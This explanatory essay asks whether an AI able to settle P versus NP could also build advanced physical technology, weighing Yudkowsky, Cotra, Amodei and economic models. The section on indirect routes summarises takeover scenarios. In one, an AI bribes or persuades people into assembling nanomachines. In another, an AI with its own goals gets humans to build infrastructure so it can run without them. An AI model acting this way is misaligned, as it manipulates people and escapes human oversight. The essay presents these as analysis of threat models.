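# Would an AI that can settle P versus NP also be able to build advanced physical technology?

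## What the question means

The question is whether an AI system's ability to write a proof that settles P versus NP, the best-known open problem in computer science, is good evidence that it could also produce a working machine of a kind nobody has yet built, such as a factory small enough to assemble objects molecule by molecule. Forecasts about artificial intelligence often use these two feats as yardsticks for how capable a machine might become. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, lists nanotechnology of this general sort among the dangers that very rapid AI progress could bring. Other people or a computer could check the proof line by line, while producing the machine would require somebody to obtain the materials, make the parts and get it to run.

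Most such forecasts concern a superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) quotes an early version of the idea from the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good counted the design of machines among those activities, so he inferred that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than itself. The passage does not cover building them. The US National Security Agency has since used the term much more loosely, in a statement quoted in PJ Media's *'Do Not Ignore This'* (2026), applying "SI", for super intelligence, to the latest commercial models because of their mathematical results.

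Under the strict definition, a superintelligent system exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Engineering design is a cognitive task, so such a system is very probably a better designer than any human engineer. But an AI that can settle P versus NP does not necessarily meet that definition. At first, people would know only that it can do one extremely hard piece of mathematics.

### P, NP and NP-hard problems

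Suppose a driver with fuel for 200 kilometres has to visit 20 addresses and return to the depot, and wants to know whether any route is short enough. If someone proposes a route, the driver can check it in a minute by adding up 21 distances. Finding one is harder. There are about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ possible round trips, and a computer that tried a billion every second would need almost 39 years to try them all. Cleverer methods are far faster, but nobody has found one whose running time stays manageable for every list of addresses as the lists get longer.

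Computer scientists make "manageable" precise using polynomial time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. For an input of length n = 100, an algorithm that needs n³ steps needs a million, which a computer doing a billion steps a second finishes in a thousandth of a second. An algorithm that needs 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which would take the same computer about 40 trillion years.

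P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP, which stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time" and not "not polynomial", is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check in polynomial time, given the right piece of evidence. The driver's problem is in NP because a route of under 200 kilometres is such evidence. The definition doesn't require similar evidence for "no" answers. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* explains that a long, fruitless search for a short route does not show that none exists. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P.

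A problem is NP-hard if every instance of every problem in NP can be translated, in polynomial time, into an instance of it with the same answer. An NP-hard problem is therefore at least as hard as every problem in NP, and a fast method for it would give a fast method for all of them. The driver's problem is NP-hard, and so is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other, an example from *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026). *Uneasy Lies the Head* estimates that tens of thousands of problems are linked in this way, so that either all of them have fast methods or none do.

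P versus NP was still open at the start of December 2026. On 3 December Fortnow and Gasarch described it as the biggest open problem in mathematics, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed it as unsolved, according to Eurasia Review. AI systems had produced claimed proofs of several related results that autumn, but none of them settles P versus NP. Complexity theorists disagree about how near an answer is. Fortnow, who wrote the 3 December post, does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". Scott Aaronson wrote in late November that he felt a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far" (Basu and Sabin, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, 2026). Both expect the answer to be P ≠ NP.

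### A theorem or a tool

"Solving P versus NP" can mean proving a theorem about what algorithms can and cannot do, or having a fast algorithm to use on NP-hard problems. Forecasts tend to switch between the two meanings.

A proof that P ≠ NP would show that no algorithm solves an NP-hard problem in polynomial time on every input. The driver's dispatcher would still plan routes the same way. Most computer scientists expect that P ≠ NP, as Basu and Sabin note. So if an AI settles the problem, it will most likely gain no new ability to compute anything.

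Even a proof that P = NP might not yield a usable tool. Polynomial time allows any fixed power of the input length n, however large. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps qualifies, but on an input of length 10 it needs 10¹⁰⁰ steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Fortnow and Gasarch accept that P could equal NP with an algorithm too slow for anyone ever to use. Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at the US standards agency NIST, told Basu and Sabin that a proof of P = NP would make nearly all cryptography breakable in theory but "not necessarily broken in practice".

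The tool can also exist, in part, without the theorem. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and the cases people care about are often easier. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. By May 2004 researchers had proved that no shorter one exists, using computation equivalent to about 85 years on a single machine, as Eurasia Review recounts. They had solved one enormous instance of an NP-hard problem exactly, without making progress on P versus NP. Conversely, a proven speed-up may be useless in practice. One of the AI results of autumn 2026 was an algorithm for an NP-hard logic problem with a better worst-case guarantee than most experts had thought possible. In *Another Step Towards Optiland*, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) predict that it will never beat the method that ordinary software already uses.

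The same post recounts a joke from 2000, when the Clay Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven problems. The joke was that whoever proved P = NP would collect all seven million, because a fast algorithm for NP problems could search for proofs of the other six. This works only if the proof supplies an algorithm that is fast in practice, and a proof without one would win only one million.

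A forecast about machines therefore depends a good deal on which meaning the forecaster has in mind. Either proving the theorem or finding a fast algorithm would be evidence of an AI's skill, but engineers could also use the algorithm, whoever or whatever found it.

### From science to a working machine

Physical technology means a working device, material, medicine or factory, not just a design for one. Developing such technology takes roughly five stages, though engineers go back and forth between them. A new type of battery can serve as an example.

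| Stage | What it involves for a new battery | Is thinking enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the science | How charged particles move through the candidate materials, and what degrades them | Only where existing theory and data already contain the answer |
| Designing | Choosing the composition, the layout of the cell and the charging rules | Yes, given the science and enough computation |
| Testing | Building cells, then charging, heating and crushing them | No |
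| Manufacturing | Equipment, suppliers, and a production line that turns out good cells by the million | No |
| Deploying | Certification, installation, repair | No |

Design is the only stage that consists wholly of thinking, if thinking includes computation. Part of the science also requires only thinking, namely whatever a sufficiently good reasoner could derive from known laws and published measurements. The other stages involve thinking too, such as choosing the tests and laying out the factory, and better thinking might make them much quicker. But testing a battery also requires a physical cell, and if the cell must survive a thousand cycles, with an hour to charge and an hour to discharge, one run takes 83 days. Engineers can run many cells side by side, or stress them harder and extrapolate. Much of the dispute is about how far such shortcuts can go.

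A proof involves nothing like the last three stages, because finding and checking it are both thinking. A computer can do the checking if the author writes the proof in Lean, a programming language made for this purpose. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, which is also thinking.

Here, an AI is "able to build" a technology if it can get a working example made, even if others do the physical work. Producing a correct design is not enough. An AI system without a body could still produce a battery by placing orders and instructing people or robots. It would be odd to deny it the credit, since chief engineers get credit for things they rarely assemble themselves. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, expects "powerful AI" to work this way. Its description, as reproduced by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is of a system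 that surpasses the most capable humans and uses a computer interface to order materials and direct experiments. The system also works at 10 to 100 times human speed, though response times may slow it down.

### Three readings of "scale together"

People who treat the two feats as points on one scale assume that the underlying abilities scale together, so that progress in one is good evidence of similar progress in the other. The phrase "scale together" could refer to at least three different claims.

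- **Correlation:** across AI systems, those that are better at mathematics are also better at creating physical technology.
- **Timing:** AI systems reach superhuman level in both at about the same time.
- **Evidence:** learning that an AI has one ability should raise our confidence that it has the other.

Two abilities can be perfectly correlated across generations of AI and still reach a given level at different times. An example with invented numbers has six generations of an AI system, released a year apart and scored on a scale where the best human gets 100.

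| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60 | 120 | 240 | 480 | 960 | 1,920 |
| Physical technology | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |

Both scores double every year, and the correlation between them is exactly 1. The system passes the best human mathematician in the second generation but the best human technologist only in the sixth, four years later. If the technology score stopped doubling after the fourth generation, the system might never pass the best technologist, even though the correlation over the first four generations would still be 1. Even a solid finding that AI abilities rise together therefore cannot by itself show that superhuman engineering arrives along with superhuman mathematics.

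Forecasters need the evidence reading because they use a feat that an AI has performed, or may soon perform, to predict one that it has not. The weakest form of this reading is that settling P versus NP should raise anyone's estimate of an AI's engineering ability at least slightly. That is hard to deny, since an AI that settles the problem is not a weak one. People disagree about how much the estimate should rise.

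Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what the answer turns on. Write T for "this AI can create the technology" and M for "this AI can settle P versus NP". Then

odds of T after learning M = odds of T before × P(M | T) / P(M | not T),

where P(M | T) is the probability that the AI can do the mathematics if it can create the technology, and P(M | not T) the probability that it can do the mathematics if it cannot. Say someone starts with a 10% probability for T, and thinks that 90% of AIs able to create the technology could also settle P versus NP. If only 9% of the AIs that cannot create the technology could settle it, then learning M lifts the probability of T from 10% to about 53%. If 60% of them could, the probability rises only to about 14%. Almost everything depends on how common it would be for an AI to be brilliant at proofs and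 unable to produce the machine. A forecaster who thinks such systems nearly impossible will make a large update, and one who expects them to be ordinary will hardly move.

### Three views

One view is that both feats depend on the same general ability, so an AI that could settle P versus NP would be similarly capable at engineering. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, published by If Anyone Builds It as an online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, goes further, arguing that strong superiority on even one or two dimensions may be enough to give an AI a decisive advantage over humans.

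A rival view is that physical technology depends on things that thinking cannot supply, such as experimental results, materials, factories and time. On this view, an AI could be better at mathematics than any living mathematician and still spend years waiting for laboratories and suppliers.

The remaining view is that the feats don't belong on a common scale and each should be judged by its own requirements. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, the research institute Epoch AI recommends estimating how long a particular AI would take to develop a particular technology, or what resources it would need, and complains that almost nobody is doing this.

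## The view that one general ability drives both

People who hold this view see mathematics and engineering as two uses of one skill, roughly that of working out what will achieve a goal. A similar inference, from a mathematical feat to much wider ability, appeared in public in 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, working with the company's model Claude. Nobody had verified it. About a week later, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that AI could soon outperform the best humans in "nearly every field". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) presented his post as an implicit reaction to the claimed proof.

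Wang gave a prediction more than an argument. Fuller arguments come mostly from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do.

### The human precedent

Natural selection never favored proving theorems about prime numbers or building rockets, yet humans can do both with the same kind of brain. The obvious explanation is that selection for other things, such as making tools and outwitting rivals, produced an ability general enough to cover number theory and rocketry. Yudkowsky makes this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He holds that a "relatively simple core structure" explains why complicated thinking machines work at all, and why humans can walk on the Moon.

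If AI training finds the same core, then AIs that can settle P versus NP but cannot engineer anything should be rare. Learning that an AI had found the proof would justify a large update about its other abilities only if such AIs are rare.

The precedent is much weaker evidence about timing. Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes in about 300 BC, and the first people walked on the Moon in 1969. Human brains hardly changed in between. Euclid's contemporaries lacked the metallurgy, fuels and instruments for a Moon landing, and an economy large enough to pay for one. Humanity took more than 2,200 years to accumulate these. An AI would start with humanity's libraries and factories, so the gap between proving theorems and building advanced machines should be far shorter for it, although we can't estimate how short from human history.

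AI systems may also not be general in the way that people are. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Questions about the Future of AI* explains the reasoning behind Moravec's paradox, the observation that abstract reasoning is often easier for machines than things any child can do. Evolution spent hundreds of millions of years making animals good at acting in a changing world, but at most hundreds of thousands of years on language and abstract thought. An AI mathematician may therefore lack the practical competence that human mathematicians inherit. The piece also offers the rebuttal that AI systems first become good at whatever has the most training data. For example, robots from the Chinese company Unitree walk well, even though walking is very old in evolutionary terms, because simulators can supply abundant training data.

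The rebuttal answers Moravec's paradox but lends little support to the argument from the human precedent. If data decides what an AI learns first, an AI could be brilliant at proofs because it had so much mathematical material to train on. Its proofs would then be weak evidence of its engineering ability. Yudkowsky accepts a version of this. He argues in the MIRI essay that an AI whose abilities don't reach far beyond its training could not build nanotechnology, because nobody could provide a million failed attempts for it to learn from. On his account, a proof is stronger evidence the further it took the AI beyond anything it had practised. Settling P versus NP would probably take an AI well beyond its practice, given how long the known techniques have failed on the problem. Even so, the AI might have generalised a long way within mathematics but not outside it.

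### Learning more from less evidence

Engineers learn largely by experiment, and an AI cannot run an experiment just by thinking. Yudkowsky answers that humans need so many experiments because they are bad at learning from them.

He makes the case with a story, *That Alien Message* (2008). In a world like ours, but with an average IQ of 140, stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second, in what turns out to be a code. After about a month and a half people have received 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte. Their scientists eventually conclude that the bits form a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. A second picture arrives ten years later, and a third ten years after that. By then the physicists have worked out most of the laws of motion of the senders' universe from about one and a half megabytes of data, less than a typical phone photograph, and the later pictures contain few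 surprises.

Yudkowsky concludes that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though it might still rate Newton's theory as more probable.

He concedes that finite data limits what anyone can deduce, because one additional bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But he argues that human science operates nowhere near this limit. Suppose that exactly one of 1,048,576 recipes for a new material works, and that all are equally likely to be the one. A chemist who makes and tests them one by one will need about half a million tests on average. If each test could rule out half of the remaining recipes, 20 tests would be enough, and no reasoner, however intelligent, could reliably manage with fewer yes-or-no results.

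But this bound is only an upper limit on how informative a test can be, and the available tests may be much less informative. A battery cell tests one recipe. Its failure rules out many others only if some theory connects them, and somebody has to have that theory or be able to derive it. *That Alien Message* itself notes that a bit carries no information about a quantity it is completely uncorrelated with. So a good deal depends on whether existing measurements bear on what the engineer needs to know. They probably do for the basic physics of ordinary matter, but it is much less clear that they do for how a particular new surface will wear after a year of use.

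The story's ending is closer to engineering. The humans gain access to the aliens' internet, read a few of their physics papers, work out their equivalent of protein folding, and have alien laboratories make molecules that assemble themselves into tiny machines. This takes three days of the aliens' time and half a billion years of the humans', so the humans think about 60 billion times faster. They also rely on the aliens' experiments, from which they learn more than the aliens did. The story doesn't separate the effect of learning more from the same experiments from the effect of having so much time to think.

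*Einstein's Speed* (2008), another of Yudkowsky's essays, gives a real example. In his account, Einstein reached general relativity with almost no new data, by asking what the known laws of physics had in common and looking for a law of gravity of the same character. One requirement was that a person in a closed room should not be able to tell whether the room was accelerating or the rest of the universe was accelerating the other way. Einstein used the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit only to check the result. Yudkowsky imagines another Earth where physicists instead keep patching Newton's theory, and accept the right equations only when evidence from clocks on aeroplanes and light bending round stars leaves them no choice. People there would insist that nobody could have found the answer from Mercury alone.

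In the comments on the essay, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson objected that Einstein had spent more than a year in a blind alley, and that his failure to match Mercury's orbit helped to bring him back. Yudkowsky himself warns that we remember the people who got to the truth first on scant evidence and forget many who reasoned just as boldly and were wrong. He advises against relying on such reasoning unless experiments are very costly or dangerous. Einstein's case does support the idea that a superb reasoner can rule out many possibilities by thought and then need only a few observations to finish. That would still save a lot of laboratory work, though general relativity was a theory and not a device.

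In the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky restates the claim for AI and mentions AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. AlphaZero is good evidence that human skill is not an upper limit, but poor evidence about experiments, because it had the exact rules of Go and could play as many games as its computers allowed.

### Design as a search problem

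When scientists know the laws that govern a device, those laws determine how any given design will behave. Finding a good design then means searching through the possibilities, which is a cognitive task. A device with 40 independent yes-or-no design choices has about 1.1 trillion possible versions. Building and testing one a day would take three billion years, while a computer simulating a million a second would finish in less than two weeks. A good designer would ignore nearly all of them from the start.

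A commenter on *10 quick takes about AGI* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that human engineers have already shown how much intelligence can shorten such a search. Evolution tried variations blindly for billions of years and never produced an internal combustion engine or a computer processor, while humans produced both with vastly fewer trials. Someone who had never seen a processor might well have guessed that designing one would take an impossible amount of trial and error. The commenter grants that even a superintelligence may need some experiments to develop nanotechnology, but thinks they could be quick or cheap. Another participant points out that machine learning already reduces the number of experiments in drug and materials research.

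These are good reasons to expect better designers to need fewer trials, but they do not show how few. Yudkowsky's favourite example has the same limitation. In the MIRI essay, he recalls that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold without planet-sized computers. He notes that one hears less of this since AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind that predicts protein structures. He is right that the critics overestimated the computation needed. But AlphaFold 2 could replace further measurements only after learning from the many structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

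Many design problems are NP-hard, but this need not limit a designer much. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, as the optimal tour of Sweden illustrates, and *10 quick takes about AGI* adds that a designer may settle for an approximation or find a way round the problem. If P ≠ NP would not hinder a designer much, then proving it would not help much either, and the proof would matter only as evidence of the prover's ability.

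The same post defines intelligence as "the ability to re-arrange matter and energy according to one's whims". By this definition, a superintelligence is a superb engineer, but people can still disagree about whether settling P versus NP is a sign of intelligence in that sense.

### Indirect routes

An AI that is poor at physical work could still get things made. In Yudkowsky's usual scenario, the AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker, where they assemble themselves into a tiny factory. The self-assembly may or may not be chemically possible, but the earlier steps need no robots, because firms already sell the laboratory work and people can be hired for the rest.

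In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discuss a larger version. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, is sceptical about fast physical change. But he accepts that an AI could in theory run a whole society by giving instructions to people who wear cameras and earpieces, and that this could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace those people. Cotra thinks a few thousand people might be enough alongside millions of robots. Lee expects it would take tens of millions of people, because so many awkward jobs, such as those in mines and on telephone poles, need somebody on site.

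The more ambitious route is through AI research. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra asks what would happen to a sector if all the humans left, and describes three stages. At "adequacy", the AIs could just about keep making progress alone. At "parity", losing the AIs would hurt the sector more than losing the humans. At "supremacy", output would rise without the humans, as it would in chess, where a human partner now only hinders the computer. She expects AI research to reach these stages first, followed by the production of AI, including the chips, chip factories and power plants.

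She thinks AI research would take about a year to go from parity to supremacy, because millions of AI researchers would replace today's thousands of human ones. The resulting systems could learn new skills, including mining, operating robots and making semiconductors, from far less data than current systems need. Planned Obsolescence describes the remaining work as mainly installing AI in enough places and manufacturing enough machines for it to operate. By the end, humans would be useless in any contest with a measurable physical outcome.

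An AI mathematician that isn't good at engineering could still lead to advanced physical technology if it is good at AI research and can produce a successor that learns engineering quickly. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describe a path of this sort. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, expects AI to start automating AI research "the way it already has maths", which could soon mean billions of agents that surpass the best humans at almost everything. Mathematics and AI research have a lot in common, including programs that a computer can run and score immediately. Factories don't share those features, so the step from AI research to factories depends on Cotra's claim about rapid learning.

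AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in 2025, presents the same view as a story. A fictional company trains AI agents chiefly to speed up its own AI research, their successors become superhuman, and those systems then direct the expansion of industry. Even the research stage needs heavy industry. Early in the story, the company has spent $100 billion on data centres that draw two gigawatts. Later, as Planned Obsolescence notes, an AI with goals of its own gets humans to provide the infrastructure it needs to operate without them. The summary of AI 2027, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that superhuman AI will have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had.

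### Institutions that know the theory and cannot make the product

The organisations that are best at theory often aren't good at manufacturing, although one might expect them to be if one general ability drove both. Google designs its own AI chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC is the bottleneck for making them. To explain this gap, Lee imagines that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings a specific machine needs to avoid a specific fault, and much of this is hard to write down.

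Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this know-how because automating chip production would be so profitable. Cotra also argues that a sufficiently general AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

The example shows that manufacturing takes know-how as well as ability, and that people acquire this know-how slowly and mostly on the job. It doesn't show that Google's engineers lack the ability to make chips, since they have not spent decades running production lines and can buy from a firm that has. An AI would also have to acquire the know-how. Its developers could give what one copy learns to every other copy, which is a large advantage over TSMC, which has to train each new engineer. But the first copy would still have to learn on real machines, at the pace they allow. The objection is therefore stronger against the claim that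 the AI could build the technology soon than against the claim that it could build it at all. Lee himself says that enough smart AI would probably "figure something out", though it might need a different kind of technology that would take decades to develop.

### Eventual capability and speed

Yudkowsky's arguments are mainly about capability. He writes in the MIRI essay that a sufficiently powerful system with a modest channel to the outside world could become independent of human infrastructure without difficulty. He also warns against assuming that events will unfold slowly enough for people to react. But he gives no timeline, and his argument about evidence doesn't imply one.

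In a passage that Epoch AI quotes, Cotra argues that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would invent technologies radically faster than humans could. A year or two into this process, they would probably develop "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology". That period begins once the population exists, so the passage does not forecast a particular calendar year. The population might arrive abruptly. Cotra and Piper estimate in *Continuous doesn't mean slow* that a laboratory whose AI could fully replace its staff could multiply its workforce 100,000-fold, and could have vastly superhuman systems in under a year. Cotra also told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that the world has a pretty good chance of changing as much by 2050 as it has since people were hunter-gatherers.

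Others make similar claims. *The future will be weirder than that* assumes that humans would develop molecular nanotechnology and self-replicating space probes within another 500 years, and concludes that superhuman AI running 100 times faster might need about five years. Dividing 500 by 100 is valid only if experiments and construction also speed up a hundredfold. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo argues for deliberately slowing AI development, but he thinks GDP might double every year even with the slowdown.

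Epoch AI divides Cotra's argument into two steps. The first, which Epoch finds quite plausible, is that AI abilities would soar once AI had automated AI research. The second is that enough of these AIs could then build the technologies within a couple of years, which would be true if a shortage of excellent workers were the main thing holding technology back. The second step requires that thinking can replace most of the other missing inputs, such as experimental results and manufacturing know-how. It also requires that an AI which excels at reasoning can become an excellent engineer, and get factories working, within months or a few years. One requirement could be met without the other. For example, better reasoning might make 95% of experiments unnecessary but leave a remainder that takes a decade.

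Cotra and Lee disagree largely about the second condition. They compare forecasts for a "self-sufficient" AI population, one that could maintain and expand its own chips, robots and power supply if every human died. Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten years. She writes in Planned Obsolescence that she doubts regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry's adoption of the necessary systems by more than a couple of years once they exist. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median is 50 years. Much of the gap comes from robots. Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are of little use mainly because their control software is not capable enough, which better AI would fix. Lee thinks that robots also have far worse hands than humans, are far less durable and cost far more to repair, and that going from a good prototype to hundreds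 of millions of affordable robots would take another 10 to 20 years.

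## The view that physical technology waits on what thinking cannot supply

Lee's doubts about robots and chip factories concern particular obstacles, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a more general account of what would hold back even a superb thinker. Economists ask how much output one more unit of labour, land or capital would add, and in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei suggests asking the same about intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Likewise, extra intelligence should help a great deal with some tasks and very little with tasks that are short of something else.

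The AI he imagines can prove unsolved mathematical theorems and runs as millions of copies. He thinks it would speed up science dramatically. But he rejects the idea that it would transform the world within seconds or days, and he lists five factors that would limit the AI.

| Limiting factor | Example | Could intelligence get round it in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones | Partly, for instance by learning from cells in a dish what used to require live animals |
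| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them | Partly, by building better instruments, such as a bigger accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting each other, small errors grow too fast for long-range prediction | Hardly at all for chaotic systems |
| Constraints from humans | Rules on clinical trials, people's habits, the behaviour of governments | Partly, by improving the trial system or finding places with less bureaucracy |
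| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | No |

Amodei expects these factors to severely limit the AI at first, but he thinks it will find more and more ways around them over time. So he agrees that thinking alone is not enough, but he doesn't expect the wait to be long.

### Amodei's estimate for biology

Amodei, a former biologist, predicts that powerful AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He credits more than half of the progress in biology to a small number of major discoveries, perhaps one a year. Most are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as new microscopes and the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often with far more talented researchers, because the same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck, and because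 many came years later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes.

That example is decent evidence that better thinkers would have got there sooner, but not that they would have done so ten times sooner, because biologists spent some of those years finding out by experiment how the bacterial system works.

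Amodei is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could fit into one year, because experiments and new equipment take time, and researchers have to repeat the cycle a certain number of times to learn things that nobody could deduce. Yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, because laboratories can work on many problems at once. The two opinions are compatible because a hundred laboratories can produce a hundred times as many results a year as one, even though no single experiment finishes any sooner. His estimate is about the output of a whole field, and extra laboratories may not do much to shorten the time needed to develop one particular machine.

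Amodei's remarks in 2026 are consistent with the essay. He told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, to within a year or two. When Patel pointed out that most clinical trials fail because the drug does not work, Amodei guessed that AI would design better drugs and that trials would then take perhaps one year. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Ruxandra Teslo quotes this exchange and objects that a lack of intelligence is rarely the biggest barrier to progress. Amodei has also written a follow-up essay about the dangers of AI. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz found it entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements.

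Better drugs would make trials smaller. Suppose 40% of patients with some disease survive for five years, and a new drug raises this to 45%. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 1,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the drug raised survival to 80%, about 20 in each group would be enough, although regulators would want more in order to look for side effects. Recruiting 40 patients is much quicker than recruiting 3,000. But measuring five-year survival still takes five years, unless the benefit is so large that it shows up early.

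### Amdahl's law

A simple formula gives the most that faster thinking can do for a project. Say the project takes a time T, and a share f of that time goes on thinking. If thinking becomes s times faster, that part shrinks from fT to fT/s, while the rest still takes (1 − f)T. Dividing the old duration by the new one gives

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

This is Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who argued in the 1960s that extra processors speed up a program only slightly if much of it has to run one step at a time. The speed-up never exceeds 1/(1 − f), however large s becomes.

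If a ten-year engineering project consists of seven years of thinking and three years of building and testing, then f = 0.7. An AI that thinks 1,000 times faster would finish the thinking in about two and a half days. Building and testing would still take three years, so the whole project would go only about 3.3 times faster. Making the AI another 1,000 times faster would save only about another two and a half days. If thinking took up nine and a half of the ten years, so that f = 0.95, the project would take about six months, a speed-up of about 20 times.

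| Share of thinking, f | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.95 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.999 | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

For a theorem, f is close to 1, because the work is almost all thinking. Most of a drug trial is spent giving patients the drug and waiting to see its effects. If a trial lasts five years, including six months of planning and analysis, then f = 0.1, and faster thinking could make the trial at most about 11% faster.

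The same AI could therefore be hundreds of times faster than people at mathematics but only three times faster at producing a new machine. Its proofs would be good evidence that it thinks well, but little evidence of when the machine would be ready.

The formula is only as accurate as the estimate of f, and nobody knows f for a technology that does not exist yet. The answer also depends on when we start counting. A project that has stalled for 50 years because nobody had the right idea has spent most of its time on thinking, even if building the machine would take a decade. The law also covers only faster thinking, but better thinking might avoid some of the building and testing.

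### Weak links in an economy

Economists apply similar reasoning to whole economies. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones calls the tasks that hold back all the others "weak links".

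Jones and Tonetti (2026) model this in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Output depends on many tasks, each of which people or machines can perform. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, much as a hospital with unlimited diagnoses but no nurses would treat hardly anyone. Jones and Tonetti mostly use σ = 0.3.

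Now suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share c of all costs, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

(1/(1 − c))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

If σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the result is 1/(1 − c). This is the upper limit in Amdahl's law, with a share of costs replacing the share of time. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2%. Jones and Tonetti assume a share of one third for all the work a person could do remotely at a computer. Infinite productivity at that work would raise GDP by 50% if σ is 0.5, and by just under 20% if σ is 0.3.

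That is very little for unlimited thinking. But the assumption that nothing else changes leaves out what the displaced workers would do next and anything the unlimited thinkers might invent.

The full model is less restrictive. Machines keep improving and take over more tasks, including research, which leads to more inventions and more automation. Jones and Tonetti run the model with two rates of machine improvement. When machines throughout the economy improve as they have in US private business since 1950, annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than under constant growth. When all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Incomes then become infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people. No real economy can have infinite incomes, but the date is roughly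 when the last weak links disappear. The main result is that automation speeds up growth surprisingly slowly until machines can do nearly everything.

The numbers are uncertain, as Jones and Tonetti acknowledge by marking the paper preliminary. An earlier version put the gain by 2060 at 19%. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each industry and when. If ChatGPT overstated the pace by a factor of two, then for private business, their estimate of how much faster machines have improved than people falls from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1.

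A deeper problem is that the model takes both speeds from the past, so it cannot show how quickly a superintelligence would automate the remaining tasks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because its author expects earlier automation than Jones does. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) adds that automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks, so anyone who thinks full automation is possible will struggle to describe a future without explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti's model implies the same. Dominic Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously economists take weak links, though in practice much of it depends on how long the last few tasks take to automate.

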